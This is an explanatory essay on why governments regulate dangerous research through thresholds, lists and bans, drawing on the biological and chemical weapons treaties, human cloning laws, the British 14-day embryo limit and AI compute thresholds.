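# Why societies regulate dangerous research through thresholds rather than bans

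## What bans, thresholds and lists are

Governments control dangerous research mainly in two ways. They can ban an activity, which forbids it at any scale and for everyone, or they can allow it and set a threshold beyond which the law treats it differently. Thresholds can be set in days, parts per million, arithmetic operations or some other measure.

A field's record of harm does not settle which form of rule it gets, as human cloning and anthrax show. France, Germany, Italy and South Korea all had laws against cloning a person by 2004, according to the country-by-country survey in *Variations and voids*. Nobody has yet cloned one, as Lin (2026) notes in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*. Letters carrying anthrax spores killed five people in the United States in 2001, as Harris recounts in *Dual-Use Threats*. Yet an American laboratory may grow *Bacillus anthracis*, the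 bacterium that causes the disease, once it has registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, the federal office that oversees the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins. The program counted 230 registered organisations in 2024, and a weakened strain of anthrax was among the agents they registered most often.

### The three parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The rule compares a quantity with a value, and those who exceed the value face more regulatory scrutiny. A full description of a threshold states what it measures, the value, and what follows above the value.

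Under US banking law, the measure is a bank's total assets, the value is $250 billion, and the consequence is closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. The European Union places extra duties on online platforms that reach 45 million monthly users. Its AI Act uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). By default, the Act treats a model as posing "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers can change one part of a threshold without changing the others. For example, a US chemical plant needs an air permit if it could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, but the value is 250 tons for facilities outside a set of named industries.

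Thresholds differ most in what happens above the value. A trigger imposes duties on an activity that remains lawful, while a ceiling makes the activity unlawful. For example, a bank with $300 billion in assets is above a trigger, so it has extra duties but doesn't have to shrink. US product safety law sets a ceiling of 100 parts per million for lead in any accessible part of a children's product. Bommasani and colleagues include the lead limit among their examples, although their definition strictly fits only triggers because it refers to extra scrutiny.

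A ceiling is a ban on anything above a set amount. The lead limit bans toys with more than 100 parts per million of lead, and that ban is as absolute as a ban on cloning. Unlike an ordinary ban, it allows lead up to that amount, so someone has to measure the lead in a toy to know whether the ban applies.

The same number can serve as a trigger or a ceiling, so a developer needs to know the consequence of crossing it as well as the number itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the compute limits in proposals for international AI agreements. It separates "strict" limits, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" limits, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. Of the four proposals that name values, two would require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit training above 10²⁷. Another would start monitoring at 10²² and prohibit training above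 10²⁴. The fourth has only a ceiling, at 10²⁵, where the EU merely adds duties.

### Bans and their near relatives

A ban sets no level at which an activity is lawful. Moratoria, funding bars and licence requirements can superficially resemble bans, and people often call them bans.

A moratorium is a ban that is meant to end, either on a set date or when some condition is met. In 2002, ten of the 17 members of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the White House, recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for medical research. The council agreed unanimously that federal law should indefinitely ban cloning to produce children, whoever performed it and whether or not federal funds were involved.

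On research cloning alone, seven members of the President's Council on Bioethics would have permitted it under regulation, seven would have banned it and only three favoured a moratorium, according to the council's tally. The majority of ten therefore appears to have combined members who wanted a permanent ban with members who wanted more time.

Congress passed none of the cloning bills that followed the birth of Dolly the sheep, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The federal government instead barred the use of its funds to clone human embryos for any purpose (Congressional Research Service, 2006). No federal cloning statute applied to privately funded laboratories, though some states had their own bans.

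A licence requirement forbids only unlicensed work. One section of Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 contains a licence requirement, a ban and a ceiling. Under the licence requirement, nobody may create an embryo "except in pursuance of a licence". This works like a trigger set at zero, since the duty to hold a licence begins with the first embryo. The ban, which has no such exception, forbids placing in a woman any embryo outside the Act's definition of a permitted one. Under the ceiling, no licence can authorise keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, the band of cells that marks the future axis of the body. The law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days at the latest.

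### Lists, dual use and purpose

Some dangers have no convenient scale on which to set a threshold. Harris points out that biological agents replicate, so a small seed stock can later yield a large amount, and limiting the quantity in the freezer achieves little. Regulators of pathogens have mostly used lists instead.

A list is a threshold on a category instead of a number. The regulator checks the organisms a laboratory holds against the list, and only a match brings duties such as registration. Deciding what to list is a judgement of degree. The US authorities list agents that they have found to pose a severe threat to health or agriculture, and they review the list every two years, so the list can change, according to APHIS (2024), the animal and plant health service of the Department of Agriculture. A final rule from the CDC (2024), the US public health agency, removed three species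 of the bacterium *Brucella* from January 2025. All three had been among the most commonly registered agents the year before.

Lists do not cover what their writers did not foresee. By early 2016, the Australia Group, an informal association of countries that coordinate export controls, listed 90 human and animal microorganisms and 19 toxins. Its members also agreed to "catch-all" controls, which cover an unlisted item when there is information that somebody may use it for biological weapons. These controls depend on the suspected use because the item itself gives no reason for concern.

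Purpose matters so much in these fields because most of the materials are dual use. Harris (2016) compares several definitions of the term in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The European Commission and the US export regulations apply it to items with both civil and military uses. The US National Academy of Sciences focused on the user, and described technologies that people can use legitimately for human betterment or misuse for bioterrorism. A group at the University of Maryland also included well-intentioned research that causes harm by accident.

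The definition of dual use affects which kind of rule seems natural. If dual use is a property of items, a list of items is an obvious response. If it depends on users' intentions, a list will always restrict people with harmless intentions as well as those with harmful ones. If the definition also covers accidents, the law has to reach honest researchers too, which a prohibition on weapons cannot do.

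The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 restricts dual-use agents according to their purpose. Its parties may not hold agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful ends. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, a country may keep a flask of anthrax for vaccine research but not for making weapons.

### Proxies and the errors they cause

As Bommasani and colleagues observe, most risks vary continuously, while thresholds draw sharp boundaries. A threshold has to rest on something measurable even where nobody can fully measure the risk, so it uses a proxy for the danger. The 14-day limit on embryo research is an example. The British prohibition concerns the primitive streak, and the number of days stands in for it because counting days is easier than examining an embryo. An embryo that develops slowly and has no streak on day 15 is still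 over the limit.

A rule that covers harmless cases is over-inclusive, and one that misses harmful cases is under-inclusive. A rule based on a poor proxy can be both. Suppose a legislature exempted AI developers with few employees. Bommasani and colleagues warn that such a threshold could miss small companies with influential and potentially risky models, and they cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It could also cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Changing the cutoff would not fix this, because a higher head count spares more harmless firms but also misses more dangerous ones.

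A better proxy can reduce both errors, but it often becomes measurable later. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test the model only once it exists and count its users only after release. If a company learns only after release that a rule covers it, the rule can hardly have governed how the company trained the model. Someone outside the company must also be able to check the measurement. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them leads to widespread "null compliance", which defeats the rule's purpose.

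Bans have the same problem, because a ban needs a definition, which draws a line in words where a threshold uses a number. Most national cloning laws refer to somatic cell nuclear transfer, the technique behind Dolly, in which a scientist moves the nucleus of a body cell into an emptied egg. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, notes that these laws therefore do not cover newer techniques. The Council of Europe's protocol on cloning names the result instead of the method, prohibiting "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another", as quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*. Scientists can also now grow close imitations of early embryos from stem cells, and Fleischer argues in *‘No nameless horrors’* that these models fall outside the meaning of "embryo" in British law.

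### Rules fixed in advance, standards applied afterwards

Legal theory also distinguishes rules from standards, and this distinction cuts across the previous one. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule in the lawyers' narrow sense, because its content is complete before anyone starts driving. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared their costs. Rules cost more to make, since somebody must work out the right content beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because each driver has to predict what a court will think and each court has to work out the answer. A rule is therefore worth making where the same situation comes up often, while a standard suits rare and varied cases. People are also more likely to act as the law intends when they can find out cheaply what it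 requires.

Critics often fault rules for being over- and under-inclusive. Kaplow replies that this confuses how finely a law distinguishes between cases with when it supplies the distinctions. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) restates this separation. A long rule with many exceptions can fit the risk as closely as a standard does. A single number fits it crudely because the number is simple.

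Numerical thresholds and lists are rules, because their content is fixed in advance. A standard leaves the content to be judged case by case, and a ban can take either form. Britain's ban on placing any embryo other than a permitted embryo in a woman is a rule, since a clinic can look up the definition. The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to a standard, because it doesn't specify how much anthrax a vaccine programme can justify and someone has to judge each case. The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. Its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations is fixed in advance, but the regulator may also weigh other criteria, and a scientific panel can alert it to models below the threshold. Predictability comes from settling the content in advance, which is possible with both bans and thresholds.

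### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What the rule measures or names | What follows | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Purpose, judged by type and quantity of agent | Prohibition | Ban by purpose |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose; also listed chemicals and their amounts | Prohibition of weapons; declarations and inspections for listed chemicals | Ban by purpose, with lists and triggers |
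| Cloning a person, in many countries | The act | Prohibition | Ban |
| British embryo research | Primitive streak, or 14 days | Licensed work before, prohibition after | Licence requirement and ceiling |
| US select agents | Name of the pathogen or toxin | Registration and inspection | List |
| US recombinant DNA research | Assessed hazard of the experiment | Stricter containment as hazard rises | Moratorium at first, then triggers |
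| US gain-of-function research | Expected effect on a pathogen | Extra review, or loss of federal money | Trigger and funding bar |
| EU duties for large AI models | Training compute | Extra duties | Trigger |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | Abilities that a model shows in tests | Stronger safeguards | Capability threshold |
| EU list of forbidden AI practices | The use of the system | Prohibition | Ban |
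| Proposed AI treaties | Mainly training compute | Licence or monitoring, then prohibition | Trigger and ceiling |

Several fields appear in more than one row. Anthrax is banned as a weapon, but laboratories can work with it if they register. British law bans reproductive cloning but allows licensed research on embryos up to two weeks old. The EU bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on developers of the largest models. In fields like these, regulators often have to decide which parts to ban and which to regulate through thresholds.

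## Biological and chemical weapons: prohibition by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both define what they ban by its purpose, but only the chemical treaty also sets quantities, as triggers and a ceiling. The United States first separated the two kinds of weapon in a 1969 policy review.

### The American renunciation of 1969

The United States began its biological weapons programme in 1943, and by the late 1960s it held agents meant to kill people, incapacitate them or destroy crops. In May 1969 the new president, Richard Nixon, ordered a review of chemical and biological warfare policy. The Vietnam War had drawn attention to these weapons, and the administration felt an urgent need to answer growing public criticism, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents.

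Staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, summarised the findings in October. They wrote that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could confine the effects or predict them well. Retaliation would also be slow, because a country under attack would have to notice the outbreak, deliver its own agents and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

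The summary set out four options, from a full arsenal down to research for defence only. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's civilian leadership, recommended research for defence only. According to the typed text, all other agencies agreed, but somebody added by hand "except JCS", meaning the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services. The view that a nuclear power could do without these weapons was therefore held mainly by civilians, and the most senior officers had not agreed to limit research to defence.

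The weapons' low price was another argument against them. The Council's staff thought that virtually any industrial nation could produce biological agents. According to the National Security Archive, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, gave Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk and limited use. Meselson argued that potential enemies could easily copy whatever the United States developed. A cheap means of mass killing would add little to the strength of a country with nuclear weapons but would greatly strengthen a poorer enemy. By this argument, even a successful American programme would do harm by showing others what was possible.

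On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence, because the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Nixon (1969) also endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty against biological warfare, but sought clearer safeguards. The Council's staff had pointed out that the United States could support the draft only if it limited its research to defence.

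The same review left the chemical weapons program largely intact. Chemical weapons act quickly on a battlefield, and the Defense Secretary's office wanted to be able to answer a Soviet chemical attack in kind. The country then held about 30,000 tons of lethal agents. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which put Nixon's decision into effect, the United States renounced the first use of chemical weapons but kept them for deterrence and retaliation. Officials were to refer separately to a Chemical Warfare Program and a Biological Research Program instead of "chemical and biological warfare." Critics condemned both kinds of weapon, so moral revulsion alone can't explain why Nixon gave up one and kept the other. Their difference in military value is a better explanation.

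Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, did not clearly belong to either the biological or the chemical programme. Botulinum toxin comes from a bacterium but cannot reproduce, so officials could class it as a chemical and keep making it. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a January 1970 paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", which Meselson circulated privately. Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins the next month. Statecraft's interview with Meselson, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, credits Meselson with that extension.

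### Article I, phrase by phrase

Britain's draft grew into the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its central prohibition is Article I, a single sentence with two numbered parts.

The parties promise "never in any circumstances" to do what the article forbids, which rules out retaliation. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but many countries joined it while reserving the right to retaliate with the same kind of weapons, so for them it in effect banned only first use.

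The convention forbids its parties to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. The list leaves out use because the 1925 protocol covered it, but in 1996 the parties agreed that the convention bans use as well. The list also leaves out research, so a government may study an agent that it may not develop, although nobody has fixed the point at which research becomes development.

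The article then describes the materials as "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". It names no organism, so the ban covers viruses designed in the future as fully as those known in 1972. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current talks on the treaty, drew attention to reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Article I applies to such viruses without amendment. The words about toxins also close the gap that opened in 1969, because they cover toxins that chemists synthesise as well as those that bacteria produce.

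The general purpose criterion allows agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic purposes include vaccines and other ways of preventing disease. Protective purposes include masks, detectors and the testing of medical countermeasures, so military defence research remains lawful. The holder must justify both the type and the quantity of an agent. A vaccine factory may be able to justify many litres of a bacterium when a hospital could justify only a test tube of it, but neither could justify tonnes of dried anthrax spores.

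The second part of the article bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. This covers a bomb built to scatter bacteria but not an ordinary crop sprayer.

A fixed quantity limit would have weakened the rule. If the treaty had allowed ten grams of anthrax, a government could have kept nine for an attack, while a vaccine laboratory that needed eleven would have broken the law. Under the general purpose criterion, even one gram for an attack is illegal. A list of banned organisms would have had a similar defect, because a weapons programme could have switched to one that was not listed. The drawback of the criterion is that inspectors have to infer what an owner intends to do with a flask, which is harder than weighing it.

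### A defence laboratory makes a new agent

Purpose is especially hard to infer in defence research, because researchers may have to make part of a weapon before they can protect soldiers from it. For example, if foreign scientists describe a modified strain of anthrax that might defeat a country's vaccine, the country's defence laboratory might make a few grams of a similar strain and test the vaccine on animals.

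In September 2001, The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in 1997. American officials considered the work defensive and lawful.

Under Article I, the laboratory can probably justify the type of agent, since testing the vaccine against the strain is the most direct way to learn whether it works. A few grams is also a proportionate amount for animal tests. Making many kilograms would change the answer, because no such test requires that much. The justification would be much less clear if the laboratory created further strains that no enemy was known to have. Its directors could say they were anticipating a threat, but a defender can imagine almost any weapon, so this justification has no obvious limit.

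American officials faced this difficulty before the treaty existed. In autumn 1969, the National Security Council's Review Group sent the policy paper back to its drafters to clarify the distinction between offensive and defensive research, according to minutes from the Nixon Library (2019). The final decision memorandum limited the biological programme to defence but allowed research into offensive aspects where this was necessary to work out what defences the country needed. The hypothetical laboratory could rely on that allowance.

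A foreign government might know that a military laboratory had made a dangerous new strain without knowing why, and a few grams can serve as a test sample or be used to start a weapons programme. The Council's staff expected this problem of trust. They wrote that a defence-only policy would be credible only if the US government made further decisions about the Pine Bluff Arsenal, a weapons plant in Arkansas, about existing stocks and about the "openness" of Fort Detrick, the main research centre. Since 1991 the treaty's parties have also asked one another for yearly declarations of their defence programmes, but these are not legally binding and many governments do not submit them.

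The same newspaper report described a CIA project that built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested them without live agents. Critics objected that the second part of Article I bans weapons and equipment based on their design, with no express exception for protective work. The project's defenders answered that a copy made to study a threat is not designed for hostile purposes. The wording allows both readings, and the treaty created no body to decide between them.

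### A ban without inspectors

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. The Soviet Union also ran the largest biological weapons programme in history and expanded it after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

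In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which Meselson at first found plausible. In 1992 and 1993 he led a team that visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility. President Boris Yeltsin had by then acknowledged that the military was responsible.

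This failure occurred because other countries had no right to inspect Soviet facilities, not because the definition was ambiguous. Article I clearly forbids producing anthrax by the tonne for weapons, and Soviet officials hid the work instead of defending it as peaceful. A party that suspects another may consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could accept this weak arrangement in 1972 partly because it had already given up its own biological weapons and did not think it needed them to respond to an attack.

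From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated in Geneva over a legally binding protocol to add verification, and the draft grew to about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their defence programmes and certain other sites, such as laboratories with the highest level of containment. Inspectors would have visited some of these sites, and a party could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

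In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no amendment could fix it. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, because much of the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons. They also feared that inspectors would expose defence work and companies' trade secrets, and that the protocol would undermine export controls. The protocol's supporters replied that visits could deter cheating without proving compliance. The American objection was strong against anyone who expected proof, but weaker as a defence of the existing treaty, which had no inspections. The other negotiators did not go ahead without the United States, and the talks stopped.

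Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged governments to use the political opening without dwelling on the details of the proposal, which were few. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the United States submitted no working paper, and that at a Geneva event in December 2025 its officials mostly described other uses of AI, such as helping governments fill in their declarations.

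By the end of August 2026, diplomats had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the working group's draft report, according to CBW Events. The figure overstates how close they were to agreement, because the group decides by consensus and no party has to stand by agreed passages if the whole report fails. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the main dispute elsewhere was over export controls, where some states want easier access to biological materials and technology and others want to keep their right to refuse transfers.

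The draft would set up another working group to develop verification measures, which might or might not become binding. It would not itself create inspections. The last scheduled negotiating session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

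### Chemicals: the same ban with numbers

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Its definition of a chemical weapon contains another general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical, or a precursor used to make one, is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The convention therefore allows a waterworks to keep chlorine for treating water but bans the use of chlorine as a weapon.

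The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. They determine what governments must declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague, and which sites its inspectors routinely visit. The ban also covers chemicals outside the schedules. The nerve agent Novichok was on no schedule when attackers used it against a former Russian spy in England in 2018, but its purpose already made it a chemical weapon. The parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on Russian scientists who it said had helped to develop the agent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

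Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk.

| Chemicals | Yearly amount at a site that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that opens the site to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin, VX, sulfur mustard and ricin | Any amount made for protective purposes; 100 grams made for research or medicine | Any declared facility |
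| Schedule 2: BZ, which incapacitates by causing delirium | More than 1 kilogram | More than 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals, such as amiton | More than 100 kilograms | More than 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors, such as thiodiglycol | More than 1 tonne | More than 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide | More than 30 tonnes produced | More than 200 tonnes produced |

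These figures are triggers, but there is also a ceiling. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, even for permitted purposes. The American stock in 1969 was about 30,000 times that limit.

An ink factory that uses thiodiglycol shows how the triggers work. Thiodiglycol is a solvent and also a precursor of sulfur mustard, the blistering agent known as mustard gas. In its first year the factory uses 800 kilograms and has nothing to declare. In the second year it uses six tonnes, so it reports the amount to its government, which declares the site to the OPCW.

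Consumption reaches 12 tonnes in the third year, and the factory becomes subject to inspection. Inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice, may stay for up to 96 hours and may come no more than twice a year. They compare the plant's records and stocks with the declaration, check that nobody has diverted the chemical and look for signs of Schedule 1 production. In the fourth year consumption falls to 800 kilograms, but the site stays open to inspection through the sixth, because the rule is based on consumption in the previous three calendar years.

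If the manager had set aside 50 kilograms for mustard gas in the first year, the ban would have applied even though the factory was below every trigger. Routine inspectors still would not have come. Another government could have requested a challenge inspection, which can take place at any site, but no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

The triggers are better suited to detecting an army's production than a terrorist group's. A tonne of thiodiglycol can yield little more than a tonne of mustard, and the United States had about 13,000 tons of mustard in 1969. A government that wanted a comparable arsenal would have to divert far more than any one factory could leave undeclared. Terrorists need much less. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with a few litres of sarin. Triggers low enough to catch such quantities would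 also cover many harmless businesses.

### Why organisms did not get numbers

Inspectors can check whether the amount of a chemical entering a plant matches what the plant uses, sells, discards and stores, so a missing tonne shows up in the records. This method doesn't work for bacteria, because they multiply. With enough nutrients, a culture that doubles every hour would grow about a millionfold in 20 hours, from a milligram to a kilogram. A government could destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from a sample too small to find.

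Biological stocks also shrink, because all biological agents decay. The National Security Council's staff noted this in 1969, adding that the United States had been replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, each year at a cost of $800,000. The size of a stock that can multiply overnight or decay in storage is a poor guide to what a country could do in a war. The amount that matters also depends on the type of weapon. The staff noted that small amounts of biological agent could infect a wide area, whereas an attacker must deliver large amounts of chemicals to a target.

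Toxins allow a partial test of this explanation, because they come from organisms but do not multiply. Both conventions cover them. Ricin, from castor beans, and saxitoxin, from marine microbes, are on Schedule 1 and count towards its one-tonne ceiling, so a biological origin did not prevent negotiators from limiting the quantity. The evidence is limited, though, because the schedules include no other toxins, not even botulinum toxin, which the United States had once made into a weapon.

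The Biological Weapons Convention has no limit in grams because microbes multiply, but this does not fully explain why it has no inspections. Regulators can measure equipment instead. The Australia Group controls exports of fermenters, the vessels used to grow microbes, from a capacity of 20 litres, and the convention's 2001 draft protocol relied on the features and activities of facilities. Theories that explain a treaty's design by how easily it can be verified must therefore also account for politics. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections during negotiations on the biological treaty but had accepted them by the late 1980s, in time for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical manufacturers helped work out inspection procedures for their plants, while the American drug industry opposed routine visits under the biological protocol.

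Even with equipment triggers, biological weapons inspectors would have had a harder job than chemical weapons inspectors. Vaccine plants and breweries both use fermenters far larger than 20 litres. Inspectors could use tank size to decide which buildings to visit, but they would still have to establish what had grown in the tanks and why.

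## Human embryos: the cloning ban and the 14-day limit

British law limits embryo research by the embryo's age in days, whereas the triggers in the Chemical Weapons Convention are quantities in kilograms. Licensed scientists may study cloned embryos up to 14 days, the same limit as for other embryos, but placing a cloned embryo in a woman is a crime regardless of the embryo's age.

### Dolly and the first bans

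To clone a sheep by nuclear transfer, scientists use an electric pulse to fuse a body cell with an egg whose nucleus has been removed, then place any embryo that forms in a surrogate mother. Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh fused 277 eggs with udder cells from a six-year-old ewe. Only 29 grew into embryos fit for transfer, and one of those became a lamb, Dolly, born in July 1996. At that success rate, cloning one human child would have taken hundreds of eggs and probably caused several miscarriages.

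The institute announced the birth in February 1997, and in early March President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning a person. In June the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised Clinton, recommended a moratorium on creating a child by cloning, through a law that would expire after three to five years. It proposed a temporary law because its members agreed that cloning was unsafe but disagreed about whether it would still be wrong once it was safe.

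European governments went further. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, opened for signature a protocol that banned human cloning with no exceptions and no expiry date. Governments gave up little by banning it, because no patient depended on cloned children. They could not permit a small, safe amount of cloning, because the first cloned child would bear the full risk. Many people also found the idea repugnant, but the safety argument was enough for those who did not.

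The protocol's drafters left each country to decide what the term "human being" covers. The Netherlands declared that the term meant only a person who had been born. A government could therefore join whether or not it allowed scientists to clone embryos for research.

Britain believed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 already banned cloning, but the Act described an embryo as the product of fertilisation, which nuclear transfer does not involve. The ProLife Alliance, a party opposed to embryo research, argued in court that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the Act, and in November 2001 the High Court agreed. Less than three weeks later, Parliament passed a short law against placing a cloned embryo in a woman. Higher courts then reversed the ruling and brought cloned embryos back under the Act. Jonathan Montgomery, a law professor, concludes in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics'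 *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017) that judges will tend to fit new techniques into the existing framework, because Parliament meant it to be comprehensive.

### Why Congress never passed a ban

In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced that he would clone a child. Republican senators quickly introduced a bill that would have forbidden the use of nuclear transfer to make any human embryo, including embryos for research. Scientists and patients' groups objected, and the Senate voted 54 to 42 against taking it up.

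The House of Representatives twice passed a ban on all human cloning, by 265 votes to 162 in 2001 and by 241 to 155 in 2003. The Senate approved neither bill. A rival Senate bill from Orrin Hatch, a Republican opponent of abortion, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, would have made it a crime to implant a cloned embryo but allowed research on cloned embryos for up to 14 days. That bill also failed. In 2007 the House rejected a ban that covered only implantation by 213 votes to 204, although hardly any of the 213 wanted anyone to clone a baby.

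Opponents of the narrow ban objected that it left research cloning legal. They argued that if an embryo deserves protection from its first day, a law that lets scientists create cloned embryos but forbids anyone to implant them ensures that every one will die. They also argued that the ban would be hard to enforce. Once laboratories held cloned embryos, a doctor could implant one in private, and no government would then order the woman to have an abortion.

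Supporters of research hoped to grow tissue that matched a patient's body. They thought the broad ban would have criminalised medical research to prevent births that a narrow ban could prevent by itself. They could also answer the point about enforcement by proposing licences and inspections, as in Britain.

Each side preferred no law to the other side's law. A ban on cloning babies was popular, so opponents of embryo research had reason to keep it tied to a ban on research cloning, which was harder to pass. Both sides also had little to lose by waiting, because nobody could yet clone a person, and in 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had asserted that anyone who wanted to try would need its permission. The pressure for research cloning eased after 2007, when scientists learned to turn ordinary human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells.

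The United Nations was divided over the same issue. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, while Costa Rica, the United States and others wanted to ban all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for research. In November 2003, the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the decision. In March 2005, the Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human ...". Britain voted against it and continued to license embryo research. A treaty limited to reproductive cloning would probably have had almost universal support, but many governments refused to separate it from the dispute about embryos.

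### How a British committee chose 14 days

Legislators had to face that dispute once doctors could fertilise human eggs in a dish. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. A US government advisory board proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, but the rule spread mainly because of a British committee that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984.

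In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock (1985) explains that the committee asked how it was right to treat an embryo, given what research might do for others. Many witnesses had wanted it to decide when life begins, but Warnock thought that this would settle nothing, because eggs and sperm are also alive and human. Asking whether the embryo is a person did not help either, because calling something a person already means deciding how people should treat it.

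The utilitarian argument was that an early embryo feels no pain and the research benefits people, so the research is right. Warnock objected that destroying an embryo harms it, painlessly or not, unless embryos do not count at all. She added that if pain were the test, a scientist could keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which nobody would tolerate. The majority relied on the benefits to justify allowing research, but not to choose the limit. Warnock calls the choice of 14 days "intuitive, and, perhaps, sentimental".

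Three of the 16 members opposed all research on embryos. They argued that an embryo is a potential person and that the law should protect it as it protects actual people. Warnock replied that an embryo in a dish will become a person only if somebody places it in a womb, and that an egg may also become one under certain conditions. The dissenters could answer that fertilisation creates a new organism, while an egg is only part of the woman it came from. The committee could limit the research it allowed, although it could not compromise on whether to allow any.

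Embryonic development provided a rough guide to where that limit should go. About five days after fertilisation the embryo is a hollow ball, and most of its cells will form the placenta and other supporting tissue. In the womb it begins to implant about two days later. Around day 14 or 15 the primitive streak appears along one side of a flat disc of cells. Cells move inwards through the streak and form the layers from which all the organs grow. The disc can still divide and produce identical twins before this stage but almost never does afterwards, so the streak roughly marks when an embryo can become only one individual. The nervous system starts to develop a few days later, so a limit at day 14 left a margin against any possibility of pain.

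Parliament nearly banned embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have ended it, but opponents used up the time available for the bill. Scientists and patients spent the next five years making the case for research on infertility and inherited disease. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research under licence up to the 14-day limit.

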